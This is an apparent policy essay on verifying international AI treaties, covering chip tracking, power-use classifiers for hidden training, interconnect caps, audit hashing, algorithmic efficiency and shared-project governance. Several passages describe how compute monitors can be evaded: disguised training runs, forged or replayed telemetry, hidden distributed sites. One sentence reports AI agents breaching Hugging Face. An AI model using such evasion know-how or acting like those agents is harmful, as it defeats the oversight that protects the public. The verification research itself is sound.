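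A fire, power failure or missile strike at one centre could also interrupt services in many countries. Some of this concentration is happening without a treaty. Epoch AI finds that the record size for a single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The MIRI draft would add less to this risk than the Delphi version because it mainly moves small clusters and leaves the big sites where they are.

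Scher and colleagues regard some of this vulnerability as useful. Other governments would know where a violator's chips were and could disable them more easily, which might deter violations. But the violator would already control the building that housed the chips. If it expelled the inspectors from a site the size of New Carlisle, it could repeat Grok 4's training in a little over eight days. Scher and colleagues estimate that scrapping the world's AI chips and dismantling the supply chain might lengthen the time needed for a breakout to a decade or more. They chose to keep the chips because scrapping them would also end the safe uses of existing AI.

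## Checking what the chips are used for

Other countries would trust a supervised computing centre only if they could tell what its chips were doing. After a government declares its chips, inspectors must confirm that the chips are where it says they are, that they run only permitted work, and that no large site has been left out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, describes six largely independent layers of checks. One uses security features inside the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes.

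### Declared chips and hidden sites

Inspectors can check a chip's location by reading its serial number on site or by timing its replies from a distance. In a timing check, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. Signals can't travel faster than light, so if the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. An operator could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but could not make it seem nearer. The check locates whatever device holds the key, so the chip has to keep the key secret. In an April 2026 review of 20 hardware mechanisms, Ansari judges that software versions of this check need engineering work but no fundamental research. Setting up a network of several dozen servers and running it for several years might cost less than $1 million.

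Hidden sites are a harder problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and shows that most of their attention goes to watching declared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as the computing needed for a violation falls. Inspectors can keep watching a declared chip whatever the threshold, and can cut its power if they can't tell what it is doing. But small hidden sites are hard to tell from ordinary buildings, and inspectors can't check how chips are used at a site they haven't found.

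### On-site inspection

With access to the buildings, equipment and staff, inspectors can count chips, trace cables, examine cameras and seals, and confirm that idle chips have no power. Ansari rates this as deployable now. Inspections take a lot of labour and reveal little about what the chips did before the visit. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that permitted and prohibited computations leave no physical traces to tell them apart.

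Inspectors could learn much more by reading the code. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart observe that inspectors with access to large amounts of code could classify the work without much new technology. Governments can therefore either give inspectors broad access to their data centres soon or wait for tools that reveal less.

AMC Insights (2026) proposes a new inspectorate modelled on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The OPCW's inspection procedures from 1997 still largely work because chemical weapons have changed little, but AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, so an AI inspectorate would have to revise its procedures continually. It would also need to keep experienced staff, which the OPCW finds difficult because it limits employment to seven years.

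### Recognising training from power use

During inference, data passes through a model in one direction to produce an answer. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to change the model's parameters and takes about twice as much computing as the forward pass. The parameters are then updated. These extra steps affect a chip's power draw, temperature and memory use. A classifier, which is a program that learns from labelled recordings, can often use these measurements to recognise training without access to the model or the data. An electricity meter for the whole building is much less informative, because a weather simulation may use as much electricity as an AI model.

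According to Ansari, classifiers had reached 95% accuracy at recognising AI training when operators cooperated, but nobody had systematically tested them against deliberate evasion. Two months later, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) published such a test in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They recorded nine readings a second from nine models of Nvidia chip, over 1,404 runs. They disguised training as other work in 421 of these runs, using 20 families of disguise that they developed over five rounds against successively better classifiers.

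The final classifier was 98.2% accurate overall. Because a real cheat might invent a new kind of disguise, Rahman and Tajdari also tested it on each family of disguise after training it only on the others. Accuracy then averaged 92.2%, but was between 43% and 87% for the most difficult disguises. These results also depend on the readings being genuine. The chip's operator controls the software that reports them, and could forge them or replay old ones unless new hardware prevented it.

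An inspector's own sensor avoids this problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. From five-second recordings, their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. It detected at least 99% of training under three of four disguises, even when it had not been trained on that disguise. Under the fourth it detected 48–88%, depending on the model. Adding a rule that detects the brief dip in power during a parameter update raised this to at least 98%.

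Disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, so a run that would normally take 100 days would take between 139 and 326. This gives inspectors more time to notice the run, but a government might accept the delay if it could not otherwise train at all.

These experiments make Ansari's verdict partly out of date. Classifiers can now see through many disguises, but they have been tested only against those that a few researchers thought of, and a state could practise evading them for years on its own copy of the equipment. Gargiulo and Kulp tested a single chip and models of at most 21 billion parameters, and they wrote the extra rule for the disguise that had beaten their classifier. Nobody has shown that the method works across a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips.

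### Limiting the network

Large-scale training usually divides the work among many copies of a model, which must repeatedly exchange proposed changes to the model's parameters. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, so a full set of changes takes up 1.34 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. If the copies exchange a set every ten seconds, each one sends about 134 gigabytes a second. Copies that only answer questions don't need to communicate with each other, and a group of 72 chips serving users might need about 1.4 megabytes a second for incoming and outgoing text. A strict cap on bandwidth between groups of chips should therefore barely affect inference but make large training runs too slow to be practical.

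In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) built a prototype with four chips in two machines and an interconnect limit of 1 megabyte a second. Training used 2,000 to 3,000 times that much. Text inference used about a hundredth of the limit, and image generation peaked at 70% of it. A training method designed to communicate less cut total traffic about a hundredfold, but its bursts still went far over the limit.

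Engineers could install such a system in a few weeks, but in the prototype the limiter and the monitor run on the operator's machines, so a dishonest operator could easily falsify the results. The cap also would not stop training inside a single group of chips. Another gap is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and developers reward its successes, because it consists largely of inference, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test this kind of training.

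### Keeping records that auditors can check

A classifier can recognise training, but inspectors need records to determine which model a developer trained and on what data. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips regularly save snapshots of a model's parameters during training. The developer would give inspectors a hash of each snapshot, a short string of characters calculated from its contents. The hash doesn't reveal the snapshot, but even a small change to the snapshot produces a different hash, so inspectors could detect if the developer altered it later.

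To audit the run, inspectors pick a stretch between two snapshots and repeat the training from the first, using the declared code and data. If this reproduces the second snapshot, that part of the record is probably true. Repeating the whole run would be more thorough but take as much computation as the original. The rules also have to restrict where a run may start. Otherwise, as *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) explains, a developer could claim that training started from what is actually the finished model, and invent the history.

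Ansari rated these methods as needing more research, partly because they were not yet provably secure. *Training Witnesses* (September 2026) gives a security proof for a newer protocol. The protocol limits the length of the training program so that a developer can't hide undeclared information in the code and claim that the model learned everything from the declared data. A valid record still proves only where one model came from. To show that nobody trained another model on the same chips, auditors must account for all the chips' time.

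In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper from June 2026, Cankaya extends the idea to inference. Devices called network taps would copy and hash everything that enters or leaves a group of chips. The operator would keep the original data, and inspectors would later choose random pieces, which the operator would produce and auditors would recompute. According to Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, taps at a data centre's outer boundary would add less than 0.01% to its initial cost, but the much heavier traffic inside is harder to tap.

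Auditors can detect false records by checking a small random sample. If a share *p* of the records is false, the chance that *n* random checks find at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 1% of the records are false, 300 checks give a 95% chance of finding one. If 0.1% are false, the same chance requires about 3,000 checks. Cankaya stresses that the number of checks doesn't depend on the size of the data centre, but the potential harm from cheating does. At New Carlisle, 0.1% of capacity is equivalent to 700 H100s, which could reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 17 days. A treaty that limits the absolute size of a training run would therefore need more checks at larger sites.

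### Limits inside the chip

Some AI chips can already prove that they are genuine and have the latest security updates, as a speaker explains in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*. Treaty designers would like chips that also count their own operations and stop when they reach a permitted total. The count would show how much computing a chip had done, which could help detect violations, and the automatic stop could prevent them.

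Ansari describes several ways to build this. The cheapest would adapt the counters already in Nvidia's H100, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and they would be the easiest to tamper with. James Petrie has designed tiny security blocks that would each have an allowance of computation and shut down part of the chip when it ran out, unless a regulator sent a new digital licence. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an H100. Another design, FlexHEG, places a separate guard processor between the chip and the outside world, in an enclosure that erases its secret keys if someone breaks in.

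Chip firms would need an estimated 18 months to 4 years to develop such mechanisms, and getting them into widespread use would take another 4 years. If work had begun in April 2026, when Ansari's review appeared, the mechanisms would reach widespread use between late 2031 and spring 2034. Governments can demand new chip features because so few companies make the chips, but Ansari thinks this leverage could weaken by about 2032 in a pessimistic case or 2036 in an optimistic one.

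Deployment could be faster because the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that growth continued and every new chip had the feature, 84% of the stock would have it after two years. The other 16% would still be as many chips as the whole world had when the feature was introduced, so inspectors would still have to check the older chips.

No chip can withstand every attack by a state with a specialised laboratory. Ansari argues that it doesn't have to, because opening and altering thousands of chips one by one would be impractical. Tampering only needs to leave evidence that inspectors can find, as with the seals that nuclear inspectors use. A more serious threat is that a state might plant a flaw during design or manufacture, which would affect a whole production run. Importing countries may also refuse chips that a foreign authority can switch off. One proposal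 is that several governments would have to agree before switching off a chip, but no one has worked out the details.

### The tools that treaties need most

Ansari's central finding is that the tools most needed to verify treaties are the least mature. A national regulator can do much of its job with cloud companies' billing records, identity checks on customers and the power to suspend accounts, but none of these would satisfy a rival state that suspected the regulator of helping to cheat. Ansari puts six mechanisms at the core of treaty verification: on-chip metering, proof of training, FlexHEG, off-switches in the hardware, physical inspection and controls on the chip supply chain. The first four still need research and development.

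Ansari wants early investment in on-chip metering and similar tools, but Cankaya thinks researchers should put much less effort into chips that two rival states could both trust, because nobody knows how to prove that a complex chip has no hidden flaws. Nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades and succeeded only with extremely simple electronics. Cankaya would instead add external devices to existing data centres within weeks or months, and have each side check the other's equipment.

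For an agreement in the next few years, Cankaya's approach looks more realistic, since no on-chip design could be ready in time. But the approach requires continuous guarding and occasional random inspections, and some of its components don't exist yet. On-chip limits might later allow inspectors to withdraw from some sites.

### When most alarms are false

Suppose that inspectors monitor 1,000 sites, and five are secretly training models. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught 98.9% of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. If it did equally well here, it would flag all five violators and about 30 of the 995 innocent sites. The share of alarms that are real is

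(0.005 × 0.989) / (0.005 × 0.989 + 0.995 × 0.0306) = 14%.

Although the classifier would be right about 97% of the time, 86% of the sites it flagged would be innocent. If the violators used a disguise that it caught only 43% of the time, it would flag about two of them and the same 30 innocent sites.

If inspectors ran the test every week and its errors were independent, an innocent site would have a 1 − 0.9694⁵² = 80% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Governments would soon ignore the alarms, or rivals would use them to make accusations.

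A second test of the 35 flagged sites, with the same error rates, would flag nearly all five violators again and clear all but about one of the innocent sites, but only if the two tests make different mistakes. An unusual but lawful scientific program might look like training to any classifier that relies on power use, so the second test should use other evidence, such as recomputing part of the site's records. Inspectors can also raise the classifier's alarm threshold to reduce false alarms, but they would then miss more violations.

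Cankaya points out that even a real discrepancy may not be cheating, because a software error or a cosmic ray that flipped one bit in a chip's memory could also cause it. If governments routinely dismissed discrepancies as malfunctions, cheats could use the same excuse, but a treaty that counted every malfunction as a violation would soon collapse. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to agree in advance on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that ends in a finding of either error or malice.

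### Protecting commercial and military secrets

A thorough inspection could expose a company's model parameters, training methods and customer conversations. At a military site, it could also reveal what the armed forces can do. Inspectors might work for a rival's intelligence service, and a stolen model could be worth more than anything the treaty protected. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices that use AI in sensitive fields such as weapons.

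The simplest protection is to collect less information. Network limits need only the amount of traffic, and Rahman and Tajdari's classifier needs only physical readings. But physical readings can also reveal secrets, so an inspector's probe could also be used to spy. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which attackers used physical signals to recover a model's structure and parameters, and other work that reconstructed users' text from traces of a model's inner workings. Their classifier did almost as well with 1/256 of the measurements, so a treaty might require slower probes, though someone would have to test whether these leaked less.

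Hashes let inspectors hold a record of the data without seeing it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes hashing everything that crosses a data centre's boundary and sending the original data to a protected facility only when an auditor asks for it. In Cankaya's later design, this facility is a sealed room inside the data centre. It contains at least three sets of computers, one trusted by the operator, one by the inspectors and one by a third party. Each set recomputes the chosen work, and a result leaves the room only if all the sets agree. By default, the inspectors learn only that a piece of work passed or which hashes were suspicious.

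Nuclear scientists have built similar systems for warheads. One of them, CIVET, analyses radiation from a warhead with software that both sides developed, and shows inspectors only whether the warhead passed. An AI audit is much more complicated, and the room would hold a rival's computers alongside the operator's most valuable data. A deliberate fault could leak one bit of information, so the parties would have to agree how many faults to tolerate.

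Zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing the private data, might eventually replace the sealed room. But they are slow. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one chip to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, 1,000 checks would take the chip more than nine days, and leading models are far larger. Ansari sees a basic conflict between perfect privacy and perfect verification, so negotiators would have to decide how much of each to give up.

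### Pilots in 2026

In July 2026, leading figures at the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two pilot projects that could help. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a system that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of H200s. Lucid Computing, a startup, is testing several kinds of checks at a government-funded research institute in Europe.

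Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* sets out an 18-month plan to fit two servers, holding 16 H100s in total, with equipment that checks where the chips are, what they are doing and which model they have loaded. The servers will keep doing the institute's ordinary work. The plan's targets include estimating computing from power use with an error of at most 10% and detecting any unauthorised move of the chips.

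The institute will direct a team that tries to defeat the system. Lucid will not see the test plan in advance, and the results will be public even if the system fails. This independence is valuable because Rahman and Cankaya both work at MIRI, which wants a treaty, and a MIRI researcher supervised Sarbakysh and Moskvin. Lucid also reports Amodo's assessment that the security of the computers used for recomputation is not on track and that nobody has started trying to break recomputation systems.

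Lucid says that this is "not a treaty-grade verification stack". Its 16 chips match the smallest cluster at the MIRI draft's threshold, while New Carlisle has the computing power of about 44,000 such clusters. Lucid considers scaling from two servers to 100,000 chips an unsolved problem, and expects the hardest part to be installing so many devices and confirming that each one is connected correctly.

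## How more efficient algorithms weaken chip limits

A treaty limit measured in FLOP becomes less effective as researchers find ways to get the same capability from less computing, even if inspectors catch every violation. A government could obey the MIRI draft's ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and still, within a few years, build a model that would have required 10²⁶ FLOP when it signed the treaty.

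If the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will fit under a limit of 10²⁴ after

ln(10²⁶ / 10²⁴) / ln(*r*) = 4.6 / ln(*r*) years.

This gives about 4.2 years if the requirement falls threefold a year, and 2.6 years if it falls sixfold.

### How fast the requirement falls

The threefold figure, which MIRI uses, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which compared how well language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text and used statistics to separate the effect of better methods from that of more computing. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) puts the total gain at about 22,000-fold, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. It also cites a critique by Whitfill, who argues that efficiency and scale grew together and are hard to tell apart, so the total may be ten times too high. The gain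 would then be about twofold a year.

The sixfold estimate is from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training computing *F*:

*C* = *k* ln(*F*) + *b*

Here *k* is the benefit of extra computing and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of *k*, which averaged 0.168, comes from comparing smaller and larger models within three generations of Meta's LLaMA, because the models in each generation shared a training recipe. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about six.

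Three generations from one company are limited evidence for the value of *k*. Taken separately, they give central estimates of fourfold, fivefold and twentyfold improvement a year, and the full range is from no improvement to fiftyfold.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Basis | Years until a 10²⁶ FLOP capability fits under 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | The older total, reduced tenfold | 6.6 |
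| 3-fold | The older estimate, as MIRI uses it | 4.2 |
| 6-fold | Ho, Denain and colleagues, central estimate | 2.6 |
| 20-fold | Their estimate from LLaMA 3.1 alone | 1.5 |

The calculation assumes that new methods help small training runs as much as large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many innovations bring little benefit in small runs and much more in large ones. If so, runs under 10²⁴ FLOP would gain less than the average, and a strict limit would last longer than the table suggests. But a single invention can bring several years' progress at once. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. Another invention like it would shorten the 4.2 years to 2.4.

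According to Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in capability. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Grok 4, from 2025, took about five times that amount. Belfield's proposed duty to notify governments of runs above about 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore have missed most of Anthropic's 2026 models. Raising the EU's threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, a recommendation Ansari cites, would have the same effect. As frontier runs grow, a fixed threshold catches more and more ordinary models, which gives regulators a reason to raise it, but efficiency gains are a reason to lower it.

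The disclosure worried some supporters of a treaty. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called it really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying computing. Another user replied that this depends on how much computing the more dangerous capabilities need, and guessed that Anthropic's strongest models take at least 10²⁶ FLOP even with the latest methods. That is a hundred times the MIRI draft's limit, so the draft would still block such models today. But it would no longer block every model that was near the frontier when MIRI wrote it. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in early 2025, and at threefold progress a year, a developer could have matched it within the limit by the spring of 2026.

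### Training spread over many sites

Ordinary training needs very fast connections between chips, but in newer methods each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their results. For a model with 20 billion parameters, one exchange is about 40 gigabytes and takes a little over five minutes at one gigabit per second. Sites that exchanged updates once an hour would spend less than a tenth of their time on exchanges. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, so the run may need more computing to reach the same result.

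Distributed training and better algorithms make each other more dangerous. If a government hid 15 H100s at each of 100 sites, and the distance between sites didn't slow training, the chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about eight days and 10²⁶ in about two years. After a year in which algorithms became six times more efficient, a model that now requires 10²⁶ FLOP would take the same chips only four months to train.

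Someone could also rent the chips. Ansari points out that each cloud company's billing records cover only its own customers, and that classifiers recognise training less accurately when a developer splits it among several providers. If the providers were in different countries, each national authority would see only part of the training. A treaty could require the providers to pool their records, which would help detect training by private developers but not by a government using its own data centres.

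### Capability from running finished models

A limit on training does not cover the computing that people use to run a model afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that this computing can also improve a model's results. A model can reason for longer before it answers, or attempt a task many times. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 50 attempts have a 92% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts are most useful where software can recognise the right answer, as with computer code and mathematical proofs. They help much less with a military strategy, because nobody can check the 50 answers quickly.

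Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Under the MIRI draft, old models could keep running, and their owners could let them work on each problem for far longer than when inspectors first assessed them.

Inference can also replace some training. A developer can have a large existing model write millions of worked solutions and then train a smaller model on them. Much of the computing that goes into the smaller model is not covered by the limit unless the limit includes the computing used to write the solutions.

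### Lower limits

To keep a given capability out of reach, the parties would have to lower the limits as fast as algorithms improved. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10²¹ after five years, below the level at which the draft now requires developers to report anything. The 16-chip limit on unsupervised clusters would fall to about five chips after one year and less than one after three. By the fourth or fifth year, the chip limit would cover gaming computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to do so.

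Negotiators could instead gain a few years by starting with a lower limit. Each tenfold reduction adds only 2.1 years if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, and 1.3 years if they become six times as efficient. Negotiators would also have to guess the rate of progress, because developers keep their best methods secret. The draft's Executive Council would have to agree on every permanent cut to the limit.

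### Limits based on what a model can do

A treaty could avoid this problem by limiting capability directly. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. A laboratory would promise not to cross each limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. A better algorithm would lower the loss and bring the model closer to the limit, even if training used little computing power.

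Kaplan supports shared measures but points to drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss doesn't reflect later reinforcement learning, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in what they can do. Rival governments would also have to agree on a secret set of test texts, since a developer who had the texts could train on them.

Tests of finished models would capture more, but only after training is complete. Scher and colleagues argue that governments must stop before anyone trains a dangerous system, and that no reliable method predicts when dangerous capabilities will appear. A government could steal or secretly use a model while its test results were under discussion. The treaty would also have to fix the test conditions, including how long the model may run before answering.

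Benchmarks could still warn that progress is speeding up. In simulations, Ho, Denain and colleagues could usually detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months. Their method also raised an alarm in 38% of simulations with no acceleration, so an alarm would justify an investigation but not sanctions. The most workable arrangement is probably to choose which developers to inspect by how much computing they use, and to decide what they may do next by testing their models' capabilities. This would miss a capable model trained with less computing than the inspection threshold.

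A third kind of limit applies to an activity. State advisers in California want power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Inspectors would not need to estimate algorithmic efficiency to apply such a cap, but they would have to decide how much human input was enough. Legal triggers can also miss important events. Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) reported that when OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, the state said the incident fell below the reporting threshold in its existing law.

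### Controls on inference

Governments could restrict what people do with finished models, especially their use in AI research. Scher and colleagues expect this to be much harder to verify than a ban on training. Companies already look for users who want help with biological weapons, but AI research is harder to recognize because a request to make a program run faster may come from an AI research project or from ordinary work on a shopping website. To tell the difference, inspectors would have to read the private conversations of a billion people.

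Monitoring the amount of use would be less intrusive. Inspectors could use a company's accounts to identify any customer that ran thousands of copies of a model for weeks, and examine only those cases. A developer's own staff could be the heaviest users, so monitoring would have to cover internal use too. It would not cover models that people had already downloaded onto their own machines, though the limit on unsupervised clusters would restrict how many copies they could run.

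### Whether a training halt would slow research

A fixed limit might be enough if a halt to frontier training also stopped algorithms from improving. A halt would probably slow their improvement. The forum post *My picture of the present in AI* points out that researchers need computing to test ideas. They also could not confirm that a method worked at 10²⁶ FLOP without a run of that size. Companies would have less reason to pay for research they could not use in a larger model.

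Other effects would work in the opposite direction. Researchers who could no longer build larger models would focus on efficiency, and the draft would let them test ideas in supervised runs of up to 10²⁴ FLOP. They could also use existing models in this research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that AI systems have begun to automate more of the work of building their successors.

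Historical estimates can't establish how fast algorithms would improve under a halt. Ho, Denain and colleagues calculate that with training computing held constant, capability would still rise by about 0.3 units a year, compared with 0.55 at the recent frontier. But they measured progress while computing was growing fast, and some of that progress may have depended on the growth. A halt would probably slow algorithmic progress without ending it. If the rate fell from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, the hundredfold gap between 10²⁶ and 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 11 years to close. This would be a large gain, but MIRI wants a halt that could last for decades.

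### Restricting AI research

For that reason, Article VIII of the MIRI draft also restricts research into better AI chips, distributed training that would escape supervision, and methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. An international office would classify each restricted activity as either controlled or banned. Governments would have to monitor controlled activities and could not fund, publish or teach banned research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal if it did not advance general capabilities.

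Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and use intelligence services. Inspectors would also check that supervised training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

These checks would work best against large organisations, where many people would know about a violation. They would be weaker against a few researchers with 15 unsupervised H100s, although so few chips would make it hard to develop methods that help only at large scale. The small number of experts is also becoming less reassuring as AI systems take over more of the research, because investigators can't find a secret team of AI agents by interviewing people.

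The legal precedent for banning AI research is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons "born secret", meaning classified from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen discovers it. Courts have not settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the US government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. A ban on AI research would be even harder to enforce, because many of the relevant methods are already public and researchers can describe a new one in a few pages.

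The ban would also affect many people who aren't trying to build superintelligence. If a hospital researcher found a way to train a model on X-rays with less computing power, the same method might work for any model, so the researcher would have to ask officials before publishing it. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that governments could abuse the power to track researchers. They accept these drawbacks because they believe that limits on computing alone would fail.

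Governments could instead limit the computing available for experiments, which would leave people free to think and publish. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log how they use their chips and shift computing away from capabilities research. In their example, capabilities research falls from 66% of computing to 20%. They argue that strong audits could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. That might be enough to slow a race between companies, but 6% of the computing power OpenAI had in 2025 is about 100,000 H100s, which could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours.

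## Ownership, access and votes in shared AI projects

A treaty that limits training and research still leaves a great deal of computing power in use, and someone has to decide who can use it. The Delphi survey's version of chip consolidation included symmetric access rights, meaning that all parties could use the supervised chips on the same terms. Under other proposals, countries would jointly own an AGI project. Either way, the members need rules on shares and votes, and some protection against the country that hosts the chips.

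### Dividing the chips

"The same terms" might mean the same price, but equal prices favour rich countries. At $2 per chip-hour, a country would pay about $5.3 billion to use 300,000 H100s continuously for a year. If it means the same share, negotiators still have to decide whether shares should be equal per state, per person or per dollar contributed.

Suppose three countries place 900,000 H100-equivalents under joint supervision. Norland has 60 million people and supplied 80% of the chips. Estia has 30 million people and supplied 18%. Suria has 210 million people and supplied 2%. The last row of the table shows a compromise that divides 90% of the chips by contribution, 5% equally and 5% by population.

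| Rule | Norland | Estia | Suria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal per state | 300,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| By population | 180,000 | 90,000 | 630,000 |
| By contribution | 720,000 | 162,000 | 18,000 |
| Compromise | 672,000 | 165,300 | 62,700 |

Norland does best if chips are shared by contribution, Estia if they are shared equally and Suria if they are shared by population. If each country had one vote, equal shares would beat either of the other two simple rules by two votes to one. But Norland would then lose 420,000 chips, which it could keep by staying out. Sharing doesn't create any chips, so Norland would need another reason to join, such as the right to inspect its neighbours' projects. Under the compromise, Norland would give up less than 7% of its chips, and Suria's share would more than triple.

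The treaty could also let Suria rent its share back to Norland. Suria might need the money more than the computing power, but Norland would then control the chips again. That would be fine if the treaty was meant to share income, but not if it was meant to share power.

Poorer countries should ask for a percentage of the shared pool of chips rather than a fixed number. If the pool grew 2.5-fold a year, as the world's stock of AI chips does, a fixed 18,000 chips would fall from 2% of the pool to 0.3% in two years.

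Even 18,000 chips could be dangerous if Suria could train anything it liked. Using 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed, they would perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about nine weeks. According to Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than that to train. Symmetric access therefore needs a separate rule about training. Some proposals avoid the problem by sharing finished models instead of chips. Countries outside the agreement might get neither. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book on superintelligence, would bar non-parties from owning or operating AI chips, even under supervision.

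### Seizure by the host country

A country can use chips abroad only while the host allows it, and most of the world's AI chips are in the United States. A host government could send police into a shared centre, expel the foreign staff and keep the chips running. It would be more tempted to do this as the project succeeded. Early on, the host would gain some hardware but lose its partners, but once the project had AGI, it might no longer need partners.

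One safeguard is to spread the sites among several countries. In the joint project that William MacAskill proposed for Forethought in January 2026, half the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The partners would not lose everything, but this split would not stop the United States from obtaining AGI. If the project had two million H100-equivalents, the American half could repeat Grok 4's training in under six days.

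MacAskill would also give the leaders of every founding country access to off switches for the data centres. The plan does not specify whether one leader could act alone. Suppose there are nine founders, each with an independent 2% chance per year of using the switch by mistake or for selfish reasons. If any one of them can shut the project down, the chance of a wrongful shutdown is 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17% a year. If three have to act together, the chance falls to about 0.06%. But a host that planned a seizure could then disable the safeguard by winning over six of the other eight founders.

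Plan A, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, relies more heavily on off switches. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a blog post defending the plan, says that either the United States or China could eventually halt the chips in both countries' data centres. A critique on LessWrong, *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, objects that this would put each economy at the mercy of its greatest rival. China might gain by shutting down everyone's chips if its own economy depended on them less. A government also could not be sure why its rival had used the switch, because experts might disagree about whether an AI was escaping control, whereas radar can detect a missile launch. The critique also faults the plan for having no procedure to settle smaller disputes.

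An off switch must also be hard for the host's engineers to disable, since they could disconnect an external one before the host government acted against its partners. A switch inside each chip would be harder to remove but still needs research and development.

Divided keys protect the model instead of the hardware. If technically feasible, MacAskill would encrypt the model's parameters, give each founder a part of the key, and allow decryption only when two thirds of the founders agreed. Cryptographers have known how to divide a key since 1979. If two holders must cooperate, the key can be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder gets a different point on the line. Infinitely many lines pass through one point, so a single point reveals nothing about the key, but any two points determine the line. A more complicated curve works the same way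 for six holders out of nine, and any four of the nine could then block decryption.

However, chips have to decrypt a model to run it at a useful speed. While the project was training or using its AGI, the decrypted parameters would be in the memory of chips in a host country. If that country seized the site then, it might not need the other founders' keys. Divided keys would protect a finished model in storage much better.

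### MAGIC: one developer and a ban elsewhere

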